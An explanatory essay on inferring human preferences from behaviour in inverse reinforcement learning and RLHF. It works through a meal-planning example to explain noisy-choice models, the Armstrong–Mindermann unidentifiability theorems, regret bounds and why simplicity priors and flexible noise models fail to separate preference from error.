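# Unfalsifiable preference inference: when contrary behaviour is explained away as the user's error

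## How does a machine infer what a person wants, and what would count as being wrong?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists have long used it to study purchases and job choices, and recommendation feeds, route planners and chatbots now depend on it. Because people make mistakes, any such method needs an account of how wants turn into behaviour, including mistaken behaviour. Preference inference becomes unfalsifiable when that account can explain every choice against the inferred preference as the person's error.

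Suppose Ana has a software assistant that plans her evening meals and currently estimates that she prefers salad to cake. For ten evenings it offers her both, and on eight of them she takes the cake. The assistant could conclude that she prefers cake. It could also keep its estimate and explain the eight cakes as carelessness, or as a temptation that overrides her real preference most evenings. It would buy more cake if it concluded that she liked it, but might stop buying cake if it attributed her choices to temptation.

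### From choices to a reward function

A reward function is a numerical statement of how good each outcome or action is for a person. If Ana's reward function gives salad a 2 and cake a 1, she prefers salad. Nobody observes these numbers. At best, the assistant can observe her policy, the full rule for what she does in every situation, including how often she does each thing when she is inconsistent. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine finds, by trial and error, a policy that achieves high reward.

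Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace IRL to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. They believe its largest published real-world use is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model to 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

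A machine could copy a person's behaviour without inferring a reward function. A copy of Ana's policy would keep serving cake on eight evenings in ten, but it would give no guidance at a restaurant with a different menu. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists the cases in which a reward function is worth having: when the machine must outperform the person, work in new surroundings, or be open to human interpretation.

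Rewards do not produce behaviour by themselves. Something has to turn Ana's liking for a dish into the act of taking it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the planner, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy are called a decomposition of that policy. The assistant sees only the policy and has to guess both parts.

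### The noisy-choice rule

The simplest planner picks the option with the highest reward every time. It fails on Ana immediately, because she sometimes takes one dish and sometimes the other. The standard repair lets her slip, and makes slips rarer as the difference between the options grows. The probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward), so for two dishes:

P(cake) = exp(β × R(cake)) / (exp(β × R(cake)) + exp(β × R(salad)))

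Here R is the reward function and β (beta) is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably the chooser picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity her picking the better option approaches certainty. If she chooses cake on eight evenings in ten, the odds are four to one, and the formula gives those odds when β times the reward difference equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

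The rule is also called softmax or Boltzmann rationality. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. It underlies a widely used form of IRL and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of chatbot answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), RLHF usually treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

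One justification for the exponential form goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. It assumes that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on the menu. If Ana can also choose soup, the odds of cake against salad, multiplied by the odds of salad against soup, must equal the odds of cake against soup. So the function that turns value differences into odds has to turn sums into products, and if better options are always likelier, that function must be exponential. As Pitis points out, the assumption breaks down when options resemble each other. If Ana also has a second, nearly identical cake to choose from, the rule gives odds of 4 to 4 to 1, which cuts salad from 20% of evenings to 11%, although another cake gives her little reason to want salad less.

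The formula does not specify what the randomness represents. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the same rule in two ways. In one, the chooser always takes the best option, but shocks to taste that the observer cannot see change which option is best from one occasion to the next. In the other, tastes stay fixed and the choice itself is random. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the two versions generate exactly the same behaviour. So when Ana departs from her usual dish, she may have slipped or she may have wanted something else that evening, and calling the departure an "error" is already an interpretation.

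### Why a learner needs a model of error

Noise in this sense scatters choices around the preferred option, which limits what it can explain. If Ana prefers salad and β is zero or more, the rule never gives cake more than an even chance. Carelessness is therefore a strained explanation of her ten evenings, because someone who chose by tossing a coin would take cake eight or more times in only about 5% of such runs. The chance of eighty or more cakes in a hundred evenings would be below one in a billion.

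Temptation has no such limit. It is a systematic bias that pushes choices repeatedly in the same direction, and there is good reason to think that people have such biases. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a free grocery delivery scheme for 389 customers in Chicago and Los Angeles, who did not know they were in an experiment. Customers chose their food a week ahead. At the door, the delivery person unexpectedly offered them up to four exchanges, and 46% made at least one. The final baskets held significantly less fruit and veg and more calories than the original orders. Random slips would have cancelled out across customers, but these changes did not. The experiment shows that what people choose for next week conflicts with what they choose for now. Sadoff and colleagues remark that the habit of blaming the later choice "is simply tradition",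 and the experiment does not establish which choice is the mistake.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats deviations from a person's preferences as unstructured noise can predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

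Their proposed remedy was to build the bias into the planner. They used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's pull rises steeply as it gets close. For example, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In one test, an imaginary diner went to a donut shop twice and to a vegetarian cafe once, by a long route that avoided the donuts. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the cafe visit only as noise. A model that included the bias assigned a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the diner preferred the cafe.

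That is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. The 54% had a seven-point margin of error, so the true split could be even. The diner was also a drawing, so there was no real preference for anyone to get right. The experiment shows that many people reason this way about others, but not that the reasoning is correct.

Still, ignoring bias can also cause harm. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. In their mathematical model, a platform run solely for its users' well-being can make them worse off by assuming they want whatever they consume. They add that it would be just as wrong to treat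 everything people consume eagerly as an addiction, and that caution also applies to Ana's assistant.

More data of the same sort may not help. In RLHF, a tired or irritated rater may repeatedly favour certain kinds of answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that neural networks often tolerate a good deal of random mislabelling, but that a reward model is likely to learn errors in a consistent direction as if they were preferences. A model that fits its raters' choices perfectly also fits their bias. The argument rests on theory and on results from neighbouring fields.

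### Two ways of being untestable

So the assistant needs room for error in its picture of Ana. The trouble is what that room does to the evidence.

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observations. The philosopher Karl Popper made this the mark of a scientific theory, partly in reaction to the psychoanalysis of Freud and Adler. He complained that "there was no conceivable human behaviour which could contradict them", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He also insisted that investigators settle in advance which observations would refute a theory. A probabilistic model like the noisy-choice rule gives every run of dinners a nonzero probability, so somebody has to decide in advance how improbable a run must be to count as refuting the model.

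Identifiability is a different property. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would fix it uniquely, because no other value predicts the same observations. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks roughly whether we would know the answer if we knew everything that unlimited data of a given type could reveal. In an early case from economics, Philip Wright noticed in 1915 that what looked like a demand curve for pig iron sloping the wrong way was really a supply curve, which shifts in demand had traced out. Supply and demand jointly produce the prices that an economist sees, much as a planner and a reward function jointly produce a policy.

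Two descriptions of Ana show how different these properties are. In one, she likes cake and chooses well; in the other, she likes salad and always chooses what she likes less. Armstrong and Mindermann use a similar pair, in which one planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, the other picks the one with the lowest, and one reward function is the negative of the other. Both descriptions of Ana predict cake every evening, so both are falsifiable, and the two salads have already refuted them. Probabilistic versions fit her choices better. Suppose cake leads by one point with β at 1.39, or salad leads by one point with β at −1.39, which means Ana tends to choose what she likes less. In both cases the formula gives cake on 80% of evenings. A month of salad would refute both versions, but nothing she could eat would refute only one.

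Some failures of identification are harmless. Doubling every reward and halving β changes neither the predictions nor the ranking of the dishes. Swapping the sign of β and of every reward also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it reverses the ranking.

Few people would take the contrary Ana seriously, but temptation is a more plausible explanation and gives the same result. If β is 1, salad has a reward of 2, cake has a reward of 1, and temptation adds 2.39 to cake at the moment of choice, the formula again gives cake on 80% of evenings, even though Ana prefers salad.

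A related result covers people who learn what they like from experience. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, call a user's bias action-identifiable if no biased user and unbiased user ever share the same probabilities over sequences of actions. They then consider a fixed distortion of experience. Suppose that Ana truly enjoys half of her cakes but registers 40% of the disappointing ones as delightful, so that cake seems good to her 70% of the time, and that she distorts other dishes in the same way. An undistorted person who really enjoys each dish as often as Ana seems to, and who starts from the same beliefs and learns by the same rule, will produce exactly the same pattern of choices. However long they watch, an observer who sees only actions can do no better than guess which of the two they are watching.

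The harm depends on the distortion. A mild one like Ana's preserves the ranking of dishes and misleads only about how good they are, but an extreme one that makes every good meal register as bad and every bad one as good reverses the ranking. The theorem covers only distortions that stay fixed. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias, where people discount whatever contradicts their current beliefs.

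Extra assumptions can restore identification. If the assistant rules out temptation and negative values of β, then choosing cake eight times in ten does point to a preference for cake. This conclusion depends largely on the assumptions, and as Lewbel notes, identification always requires a model of some kind.

A model of Ana may be so flexible that it fits whatever she does. It then predicts nothing, and Popper's complaint about unfalsifiable theories applies to the whole model. A short mathematical proof addresses whether a planner can always be found that reconciles a given preference with a given behaviour.

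A preference claim can also be untestable inside a model that forecasts well. Suppose the assistant explains Ana's choices by temptation and predicts that she will take cake on 80% of evenings from now on. Her later dinners could show that forecast to be wrong, but not the claim that she prefers salad, because the assistant fitted the strength of the temptation to her earlier dinners. If she had taken cake on nine evenings instead of eight, the assistant could have kept the claim by raising that strength from 2.39 to 3.20. An engineer who checks only how well the assistant predicts her dinners won't detect this problem.

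## Can any behaviour be matched to any preference?

Any behaviour can be matched to any preference if there is no limit on how strange the planner, the process assumed to turn preferences into behaviour, may be. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this, and also concluded that a preference for simple explanations would not single out the sensible answer. They proved part of that second conclusion and conjectured the rest, and critics have mostly disputed the conjecture.

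The argument starts with a machine that has a perfect model of a person's policy and can predict the person's every action in every situation. More observation would add no information, so any remaining doubt about the person's preferences cannot come from a shortage of data.

The proofs concern people who always act the same way in the same situation, so the example of Ana's dinners needs one more detail. Suppose she ate all eight cakes after working days and both salads on days off. Her policy is then cake after work and salad on days off, and the assistant knows this for certain.

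### Every reward function fits every policy

Write π for a policy, R for a reward function and p for a planner, so that p(R) is the policy the planner produces from R. Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, some reward function R gives p(R) = π.

A planner that returns π for every reward function proves the first part, because it returns π for R, which is all the theorem requires. The second part only states what it means for a planner to be able to produce π.

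Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call the proof trivial, but it implies that behaviour can rule out some planners but no reward function. Eating cake even once rules out a planner that returns salad for every evening. The proof also works with a less crude planner, one that serves every other reward function faultlessly and goes wrong only for people who prefer salad.

The same gap appears when the assistant reasons with probabilities. It needs to know how likely Ana's policy would be if she had a given reward function, and to work that out it has to average over planners:

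P(π | R) = sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Here P(p) is the probability the assistant gives each planner before seeing any of Ana's behaviour, so it cannot come from her dinners. Suppose the assistant considers only two reward functions, one that favours salad and one that favours cake, and treats all planners as equally likely. With two kinds of evening and two dishes, there are four possible policies. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 planners. For each reward function, four of the 16 planners produce Ana's policy. Her policy therefore has a probability of one quarter under either reward function, and observing it does not change the assistant's beliefs about which dish she prefers.

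Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption. The "is" here is Ana's behaviour, and the "ought" is the reward function that the assistant should serve.

### Three decompositions that fit perfectly

Some decompositions reproduce a policy exactly but are no use for learning about the person. Armstrong and Mindermann call these degenerate and build three that work for any policy.

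One explanation pairs a reward function that is zero everywhere with an indifferent planner, which returns Ana's policy π whatever the reward. Here Ana follows a routine and cares about nothing. Another uses the greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and gives Ana a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else. The last, the contrary Ana again, negates that reward function and uses an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The table compares these with a more human account, in which Ana prefers salad but gives in to temptation after work.

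| Evening and dish | Does Ana take it? | Indifferent planner: reward | Greedy planner: reward | Anti-greedy planner: reward | Tempted salad-lover: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After work, cake | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| After work, salad | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Day off, cake | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Day off, salad | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

All four accounts will always predict the same dinners, but they differ on what the assistant should serve. If Ana is indifferent, it doesn't matter. If she is greedy, the assistant should keep serving what she picks. If she is anti-greedy, it should serve the opposite, with salad after work and cake on days off. If she is a tempted salad-lover, it should serve salad every evening.

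The greedy column also shows that contrary behaviour can be explained away without assuming bias. If a reward function may depend on the situation in any way, every behaviour is perfectly rational under some reward function. Ana's dinners therefore cannot disprove the claim that she never makes mistakes, just as they cannot disprove the claim that she makes one after every working day.

### What a wrong guess can cost

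Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy for the same reward function. Suppose the assistant now chooses Ana's dinners itself, serving salad on a share x of evenings and cake on the rest. Her favourite dish is worth 1 to her and the other dish 0. The assistant's average regret per evening is then 1 − x if she prefers salad and x if she prefers cake. At least one of these is always a half or more, and the largest possible regret is 1.

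*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a study of machines whose reward signal may be false, gives the general result. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of t steps, and pair every reward function R with its mirror image, 1 − R. A policy that collects a total of G under R collects t − G under the mirror image. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect under R. The policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible total, is M − G under R. Under the mirror image, the best possible total is t − m, so the regret is (t − m) − (t − G), or G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy under R, no policy can guarantee a regret below half that of the worst policy.

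Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to preference inference by treating human behaviour as a corrupted version of ideal behaviour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later extended the bound to a broader family of reward functions. If the family is varied enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value under at least one reward function in it.

This bound is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, including one on which Ana detests everything she eats, so it does not predict how a real assistant would perform. It does show that behaviour alone cannot support a guarantee. The bound applies to an assistant that hedges, whereas one that serves salad every evening risks the whole loss.

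*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limit on a machine that reads an archive of someone's past. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive but the person would prefer a different action in each, the machine must be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the archive is.

### The ambiguity that more observation can cure

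Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have known since Ng and Russell's 2000 paper that behaviour does not fix a reward function. Most of them have studied a milder version of the problem, in which the planner is known. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed a perfectly rational agent and divided the ambiguity into two types. Representational ambiguity is harmless, such as doubling every reward or adding 5 to each. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour only in environments the observer has not yet tried. Watching the agent in other environments can resolve it, and Amin and Singh proved that a small number is enough if the experimenter can freely choose what each action leads to.

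Potential shaping is the best-known source of experimental ambiguity. Suppose Ana walks to a bakery and eats a cake. She may dislike the walk (−1) and like the cake (+3). Or she may enjoy the walk (+1), like the cake less (+1), and hate leaving the bakery empty-handed (−2). On both accounts, the outing is worth 2 with cake and −1 without it, so she makes the same choices.

The general recipe assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every situation s. If an action leads from s to s′, then

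new reward = old reward + Φ(s) − γ × expected value of Φ(s′)

where γ is the discount factor, which says how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later. What the formula subtracts at one step it adds back at the next, so a whole course of action changes in value only by the potential of its starting point, and no choice can affect that. In the bakery example, γ is 1, the bakery has a potential of −2 and every other place has 0.

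When the person follows the noisy-choice rule with a known β, their behaviour determines their reward function except for an added potential. Kang proves that adding a potential never changes the policy, and credits earlier work by Magnac and Thesmar and by Cao and colleagues for the converse, that two reward functions that produce the same policy always differ by a potential. Economists often remove this remaining ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every situation. In a classic model of a bus depot, for example, the modeller sets the cost of replacing an engine in advance. Observing the person in different surroundings can also help. If somebody offers Ana a walk with no bakery on the way, whether she accepts will show whether she likes walking.

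*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) keeps the noisy-choice planner fixed and proves that, for a standard class of reward functions, the squared error in the estimated reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The guarantee holds even if no reward function in the class reproduces the person's behaviour exactly, but the estimate then approaches the one that fits best. If temptation explains Ana's cakes, more dinners would quickly lead the assistant to conclude that she prefers cake after work.

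With weaker assumptions about the planner, an observer can infer less about preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what they want, and assumes only that their average regret falls to zero over time. In general, an observer can then infer the person's preferred action in each situation, but not how the other actions compare. Even this weak assumption excludes someone who gives in to the same temptation forever.

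None of these fixes removes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. New environments help in Amin and Singh's setting because they assume the agent is rational, so its behaviour in every environment has to fit the same reward function. If the observer can also revise the planner, they can explain each surprise by changing the planner and leaving the reward function alone.

### Two bidders who bid alike

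In a well-known experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security number before naming a price for various goods, and those with higher digits offered more. Psychologists call this anchoring. Suppose an announcer at an auction mentions either 60 or 0 before each sale. One bidder offers €50 for milk chocolate after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate, the bidder offers €40 after hearing 60 and €20 after hearing 0.

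The obvious explanation is that milk chocolate is worth €40 to this person and dark €30, and that hearing the number moves each bid by €10. But a bidder with no bias would behave the same way if they enjoyed naming a price close to a number they had just heard, enough to move each bid by €10. Both bidders value the chocolates the same way, but a third explanation reverses the ranking. Dark chocolate might be worth €40 to the bidder and milk €30, while labelling the milk chocolate "sweet" adds €10 to any bid for it and labelling the dark "sour" takes €10 off. With the same anchoring effect added, the bids would be identical to those in the first two cases.

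A further experiment, in which the bidder chooses which number the announcer mentions, can't conclusively rule out the number-lover theory. Someone who enjoys matching numbers should ask for 0, so they can match it at a low price. Someone who knows they are prone to anchoring should ask for the chocolate's real value to them, so that the number does no harm. Even if the bidder asks for 40 before bidding on the milk chocolate, the number-lover theory can survive by adding that the bidder also enjoys stating their true valuation when asked for a number. Most people would give up on the theory at this point because the added assumption is so contrived, but in doing so they rely on a judgement about which explanation is simpler.

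### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have data that many theories fit, and they commonly follow Occam's razor and choose a simple one. This usually resolves the kind of ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved, but their main contribution is an argument that it fails when inferring preferences from behaviour.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. This length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible account of Ana in one symbol and every other account in a million. To exclude such rigged languages, the argument requires that a few basic operations have short programs: running a planner on a reward function, wrapping a policy in an indifferent planner, turning a policy into a reward for following it, attaching a zero reward or a greedy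 planner, and negating a planner and a reward function together. A language is "c-reasonable" if converting any decomposition into one of the degenerate ones, or into its own negation, adds at most c to the length of its shortest program.

By Proposition 7, the three degenerate decompositions are then within c of the simplest decomposition. The proof starts from the simplest decomposition, whatever it is, and runs that decomposition's planner on its reward function to get Ana's policy. It then wraps the policy in an indifferent planner and attaches the zero reward. These steps add at most c to the length, and similar steps produce the greedy and anti-greedy versions.

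Proposition 8 extends the sign swap behind the contrary Ana to every planner. For any planner p, −p is the planner that does with a reward function R what p would do with −R. Applying −p to −R therefore gives the same policy as applying p to R. So every decomposition, including the right one, has a counterpart with the opposite reward function, and the lengths of the two decompositions differ by at most c.

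Both propositions are proved, but c can be large enough to matter. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit of program, so a gap of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one against the longer explanation. The propositions therefore do not show that the degenerate accounts are as probable as the simplest one. The gap is probably tiny for the negated twin, since a programmer can turn a maximiser into a minimiser by changing one word.

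Other measures of simplicity are not obviously better. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a penalty for slow programs, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. A penalty on complicated reward functions favours the zero reward, and a penalty on complicated planners favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate accounts, but a mixture that uses an indifferent planner in some situations and a greedy one in the rest could still meet that requirement.

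So far nothing shows that Occam's razor would reject the sensible account, which might itself be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not, and they offer three arguments:

- A full account of someone's biases has to hold a great deal of detail, such as why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- Judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. They differ between Americans and Indians and between individuals, and people's judgements of their own values shift with the order of the questions. An account that matches one set of judgements must contain information that the behaviour does not.
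- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences for a very long time, and have not found one.

They describe these arguments as mostly qualitative. A precise definition of a "reasonable" account would probably have solved the whole problem already.

### Is the sensible account really more complicated?

Critics have replied that all this shows only that the sensible account is complicated. For the argument to work, the sensible account would also have to be more complicated than the shortest program that generates Ana's behaviour, and that program may be very long too, since brains are intricate. If Ana really does weigh up the dishes and then give in when she is tired, the sensible account could itself be the shortest program. The degenerate accounts would then be slightly longer, because each of them contains her policy, and the shortest way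 to write down that policy would be the sensible account.

An account of behaviour can contain more information than the behaviour itself without being longer. A reader can't tell from the list 2, 4, 6, 8 whether a program doubled 1, 2, 3 and 4 or started at 2 and kept adding two. The program's code specifies which method it used, and the program can still be the shortest way to produce the list.

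The critics also think the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would make Occam's razor useless in physics. Someone could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting point and a law that lists every event in order, or with a starting point that lists every event and laws that do nothing. Few people conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless in physics, even though physicists have not found the final laws either.

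The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because a physicist can test whether one law holds from many starting points, but nobody can give Ana a reward function of their choice and see what her planner does with it. The logical objection is sound, though. The sensible account has to specify how far each of Ana's choices falls short of what she wants. It is longer than her policy only if no short program could work out those shortfalls from the policy, and nobody has shown that. Centuries of failed attempts are weak evidence, because a program can be short but extremely hard to find.

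Proposition 8 is a problem even if the critics are right. Suppose the sensible account is the simplest of all and its negated twin is three bits longer. The assistant would then consider the twin one-eighth as likely as the sensible account, even though acting on the twin would mean choosing the worst dinner available. In physics, by contrast, two theories that differ only by a double negation predict the same experimental results, so confusing them does little harm.

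The shortest program might also contain no reward function. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains behaviour as pattern completion, in which people work out what to do from their memories, social setting and sense of who they are. Rational choice is one of the norms they learn. The theory's proponents consider it simpler than alternatives that need both a utility-maximising mechanism and a utility function for every context. If they are right, the simplest account of Ana would have no part that plainly represents what she wants, and somebody would have to decide which part to call her preference. But the simplicity claim is informal, and a theory that can treat any regularity as a learned norm may itself fit almost any behaviour.

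### Deciding what counts as a mistake

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the theorems in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He assumes unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks only for a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this version of the problem wide open. Engineers normally choose between models by accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model of Ana would only reproduce her behaviour, mistakes included. To do better than Ana at getting what she wants, the assistant has to know which parts of her behaviour to discard. That depends on the model of her errors, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair".

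He allows an exception for narrow tasks in which people act almost rationally and a simple model of error is about right. His example is driving from one place to another, which fits the success of IRL in Google Maps. He doubts that the approach would work for designing a city or running a company. He is assessing the current state of research, and accepts that cognitive science might one day provide an answer, although he thinks it more likely to show that the question was badly posed.

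Behaviour alone cannot settle what counts as a preference and what counts as an error. That takes what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. The theorem applies to people too, so they must make such assumptions all the time, yet they often agree about who is being irrational. The essay *Three anchorings* illustrates this with three pairs of chocolate sales. In the first pair, buyers hear different random numbers. In the second, one of the sellers is rude. In the third, one of the chocolates tastes disgusting. A single detail changes the price each time, so the behaviour has the same form throughout. The essay predicts that nearly everyone would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the taste a preference, and that people would argue about the rude seller. These predictions are not survey results, but they are easy to believe.

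This hope is slightly at odds with the argument for the conjecture, which relies on people disagreeing about rationality. Both can be true if people agree about most cases and differ over the rest. An assistant that borrowed human judgement could then rely on it for random numbers, but much less for rude sellers and perhaps cake.

More recent proposals add the missing information in other ways. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that simplicity is not enough, and trains the machine on examples with known rewards so that it learns how rewards lead to behaviour. Someone has to confirm those rewards, and the machine has to assume that the next person will make the same kinds of mistake. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists reliable statements of preference among the things that can distinguish two otherwise identical worlds. The statements have to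 be reliable because telling the assistant something is also behaviour. If Ana says that she prefers salad, some planner would have her say it out of politeness.

A small normative assumption can determine which preference the assistant infers. Suppose it assumes that Ana's tastes are the same on workdays and days off. If it also assumes that she chooses well on her days off, it will infer that she prefers salad and that the cakes are mistakes. If it assumes instead that she chooses well after work, it will infer that she prefers cake and that the salads are mistakes.

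## Do restricted models of noise and bias also fit everything?

In practice, modellers restrict what the planner can do. Economists and engineers usually assume that people pick the better option apart from some noise, or that they have one particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the present. But if the modeller may choose the shape of the noise, a noise model fits any choice frequencies from a single menu, whatever the person wants. A standard model of present bias rules out some behaviour, but the behaviour it allows often fits every strength of the bias equally well.

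### Noise that favours the worse dish

The noisy-choice rule never favours the worse dish, but only because of the particular shape of its noise. Suppose salad is worth 10 to Ana and cake only 2, and over a long run of evenings she takes cake 90% of the time. Each evening she misjudges both dishes and takes the one that seems better. Her errors are as follows:

- For cake, the error is +12 with probability 0.9 and −108 with probability 0.1.
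- For salad, the error is +2 or −2 with equal probability.

Both errors average zero, since 0.9 × 12 equals 0.1 × 108. On nine evenings in ten, cake seems worth 14 and salad at most 12, so she takes cake. On the tenth, cake seems worth −106 and she takes salad. The model fits her behaviour exactly while assigning salad five times the value of cake to her. To match the original example, where she takes cake eight times in ten, the modeller only has to change the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 and the large negative error to −48.

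Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, whatever the payoffs, independent errors averaging zero can match any choice frequencies exactly, as long as every action is sometimes chosen. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a model of games in which each player responds imperfectly to the other players' imperfect play. It had fitted experimental data so well that some economists wanted it to replace Nash equilibrium, the standard concept, in which every player responds perfectly. The proof shows that a good fit in a single game means little if the errors may take any shape. It deals with one player at a time, so it also covers a person choosing alone.

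With more than two dishes, the modeller puts them in any order and makes the errors on earlier dishes large enough to outweigh everything after them. Ana then takes the first dish whose error is positive, or the last dish if she reaches it. Suppose she takes cake on 50% of evenings, soup on 30% and salad on 20%. Cake's error must be positive 50% of the time, and soup's must be positive 60% of the time, because she takes soup on 30 of every 50 evenings when she doesn't take cake.

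Giving both dishes the same error distribution does not help if the errors can depend on each other. Suppose salad's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −50 and 50, and cake's error is 10 points higher, with 100 subtracted whenever the result would exceed 50. Each error then has the same distribution, but on 90% of evenings cake gets a 10-point advantage, which outweighs the 8-point difference in value.

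Requiring errors to average zero is a weak restriction. People usually use "noise" to mean errors that push one way as often as the other. In the first construction, Ana's error pushes her towards cake on nine evenings in ten, much as a temptation would, and the average is zero only because of a rare, enormous aversion.

Experimenters set the payoffs in their games, so for them the theorem means that the model will fit any data. An assistant has a worse problem because it doesn't know what the dishes are worth to Ana. Haile and colleagues point out that her choice frequencies from one menu contain no information about her values for the dishes, since any values fit any frequencies.

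### Assumptions that make noise testable

The simplest remedy is to require errors that are independent of each other and follow the same distribution. The errors then favour neither dish, so Ana chooses the one she prefers at least half the time. If she chose cake on 90% of evenings over a long run, that would refute the claim that she prefers salad.

The noisy-choice rule, which economists call the logit form, is stricter still. Suppose three dishes are worth 1, 2 and 3 to Ana, and she chooses the best four times as often as the worst. Under this rule, she must choose the middle one exactly twice as often as the worst, and any other frequency refutes the rule for those values.

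When an assistant has to infer the values from choices on a single menu, fixing the noise gives it a definite ranking of the dishes, but no observation can show that the noise has a different shape. Haile and colleagues mention a 1994 result by the economist Steven Berry that, for any given distribution of errors, values can be found to fit any choice frequencies. If Ana takes cake 90% of the time instead of 80%, the logit form fits this by giving cake a bigger lead in value.

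A less specific remedy restricts behaviour directly. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, define a regular quantal response by four axioms. Every option has some chance of being chosen, and small changes in value cause no jumps in behaviour. People choose an option more often when its value rises, and choose better options more often than worse ones. Goeree and colleagues apply these axioms to matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. When one payoff is 9 and the rest are 1 or −1, only a sixth of all possible combinations of choice frequencies satisfy the axioms.

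The last axiom rules out the preference for salad, and it can fail for ordinary reasons. Goeree and colleagues consider three options worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent, normally distributed errors. The worst option's error has a variance of 10, and the other two errors each have a variance of 0.01. They say the worst option is chosen about half the time, but these variances give about 26%. Either way, the middle option is almost never chosen, although it is better than the worst one on average. A dish that Ana sometimes adores and sometimes can't stand could beat a dish that she always mildly likes. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

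Another approach allows any distribution of errors but assumes that it stays the same from one situation to the next. Suppose a point of value is worth a euro to Ana, and the assistant offers her €100 to take the cake. If her errors really are +12 and −108, then on one evening in ten taking the cake still seems to be worth −6, and she turns the money down. Few people would refuse €100 over a slice of cake, so the offer would probably show that the rigged model is wrong. Its defender couldn't reply that the money had changed her errors, because this approach assumes that they don't change between situations.

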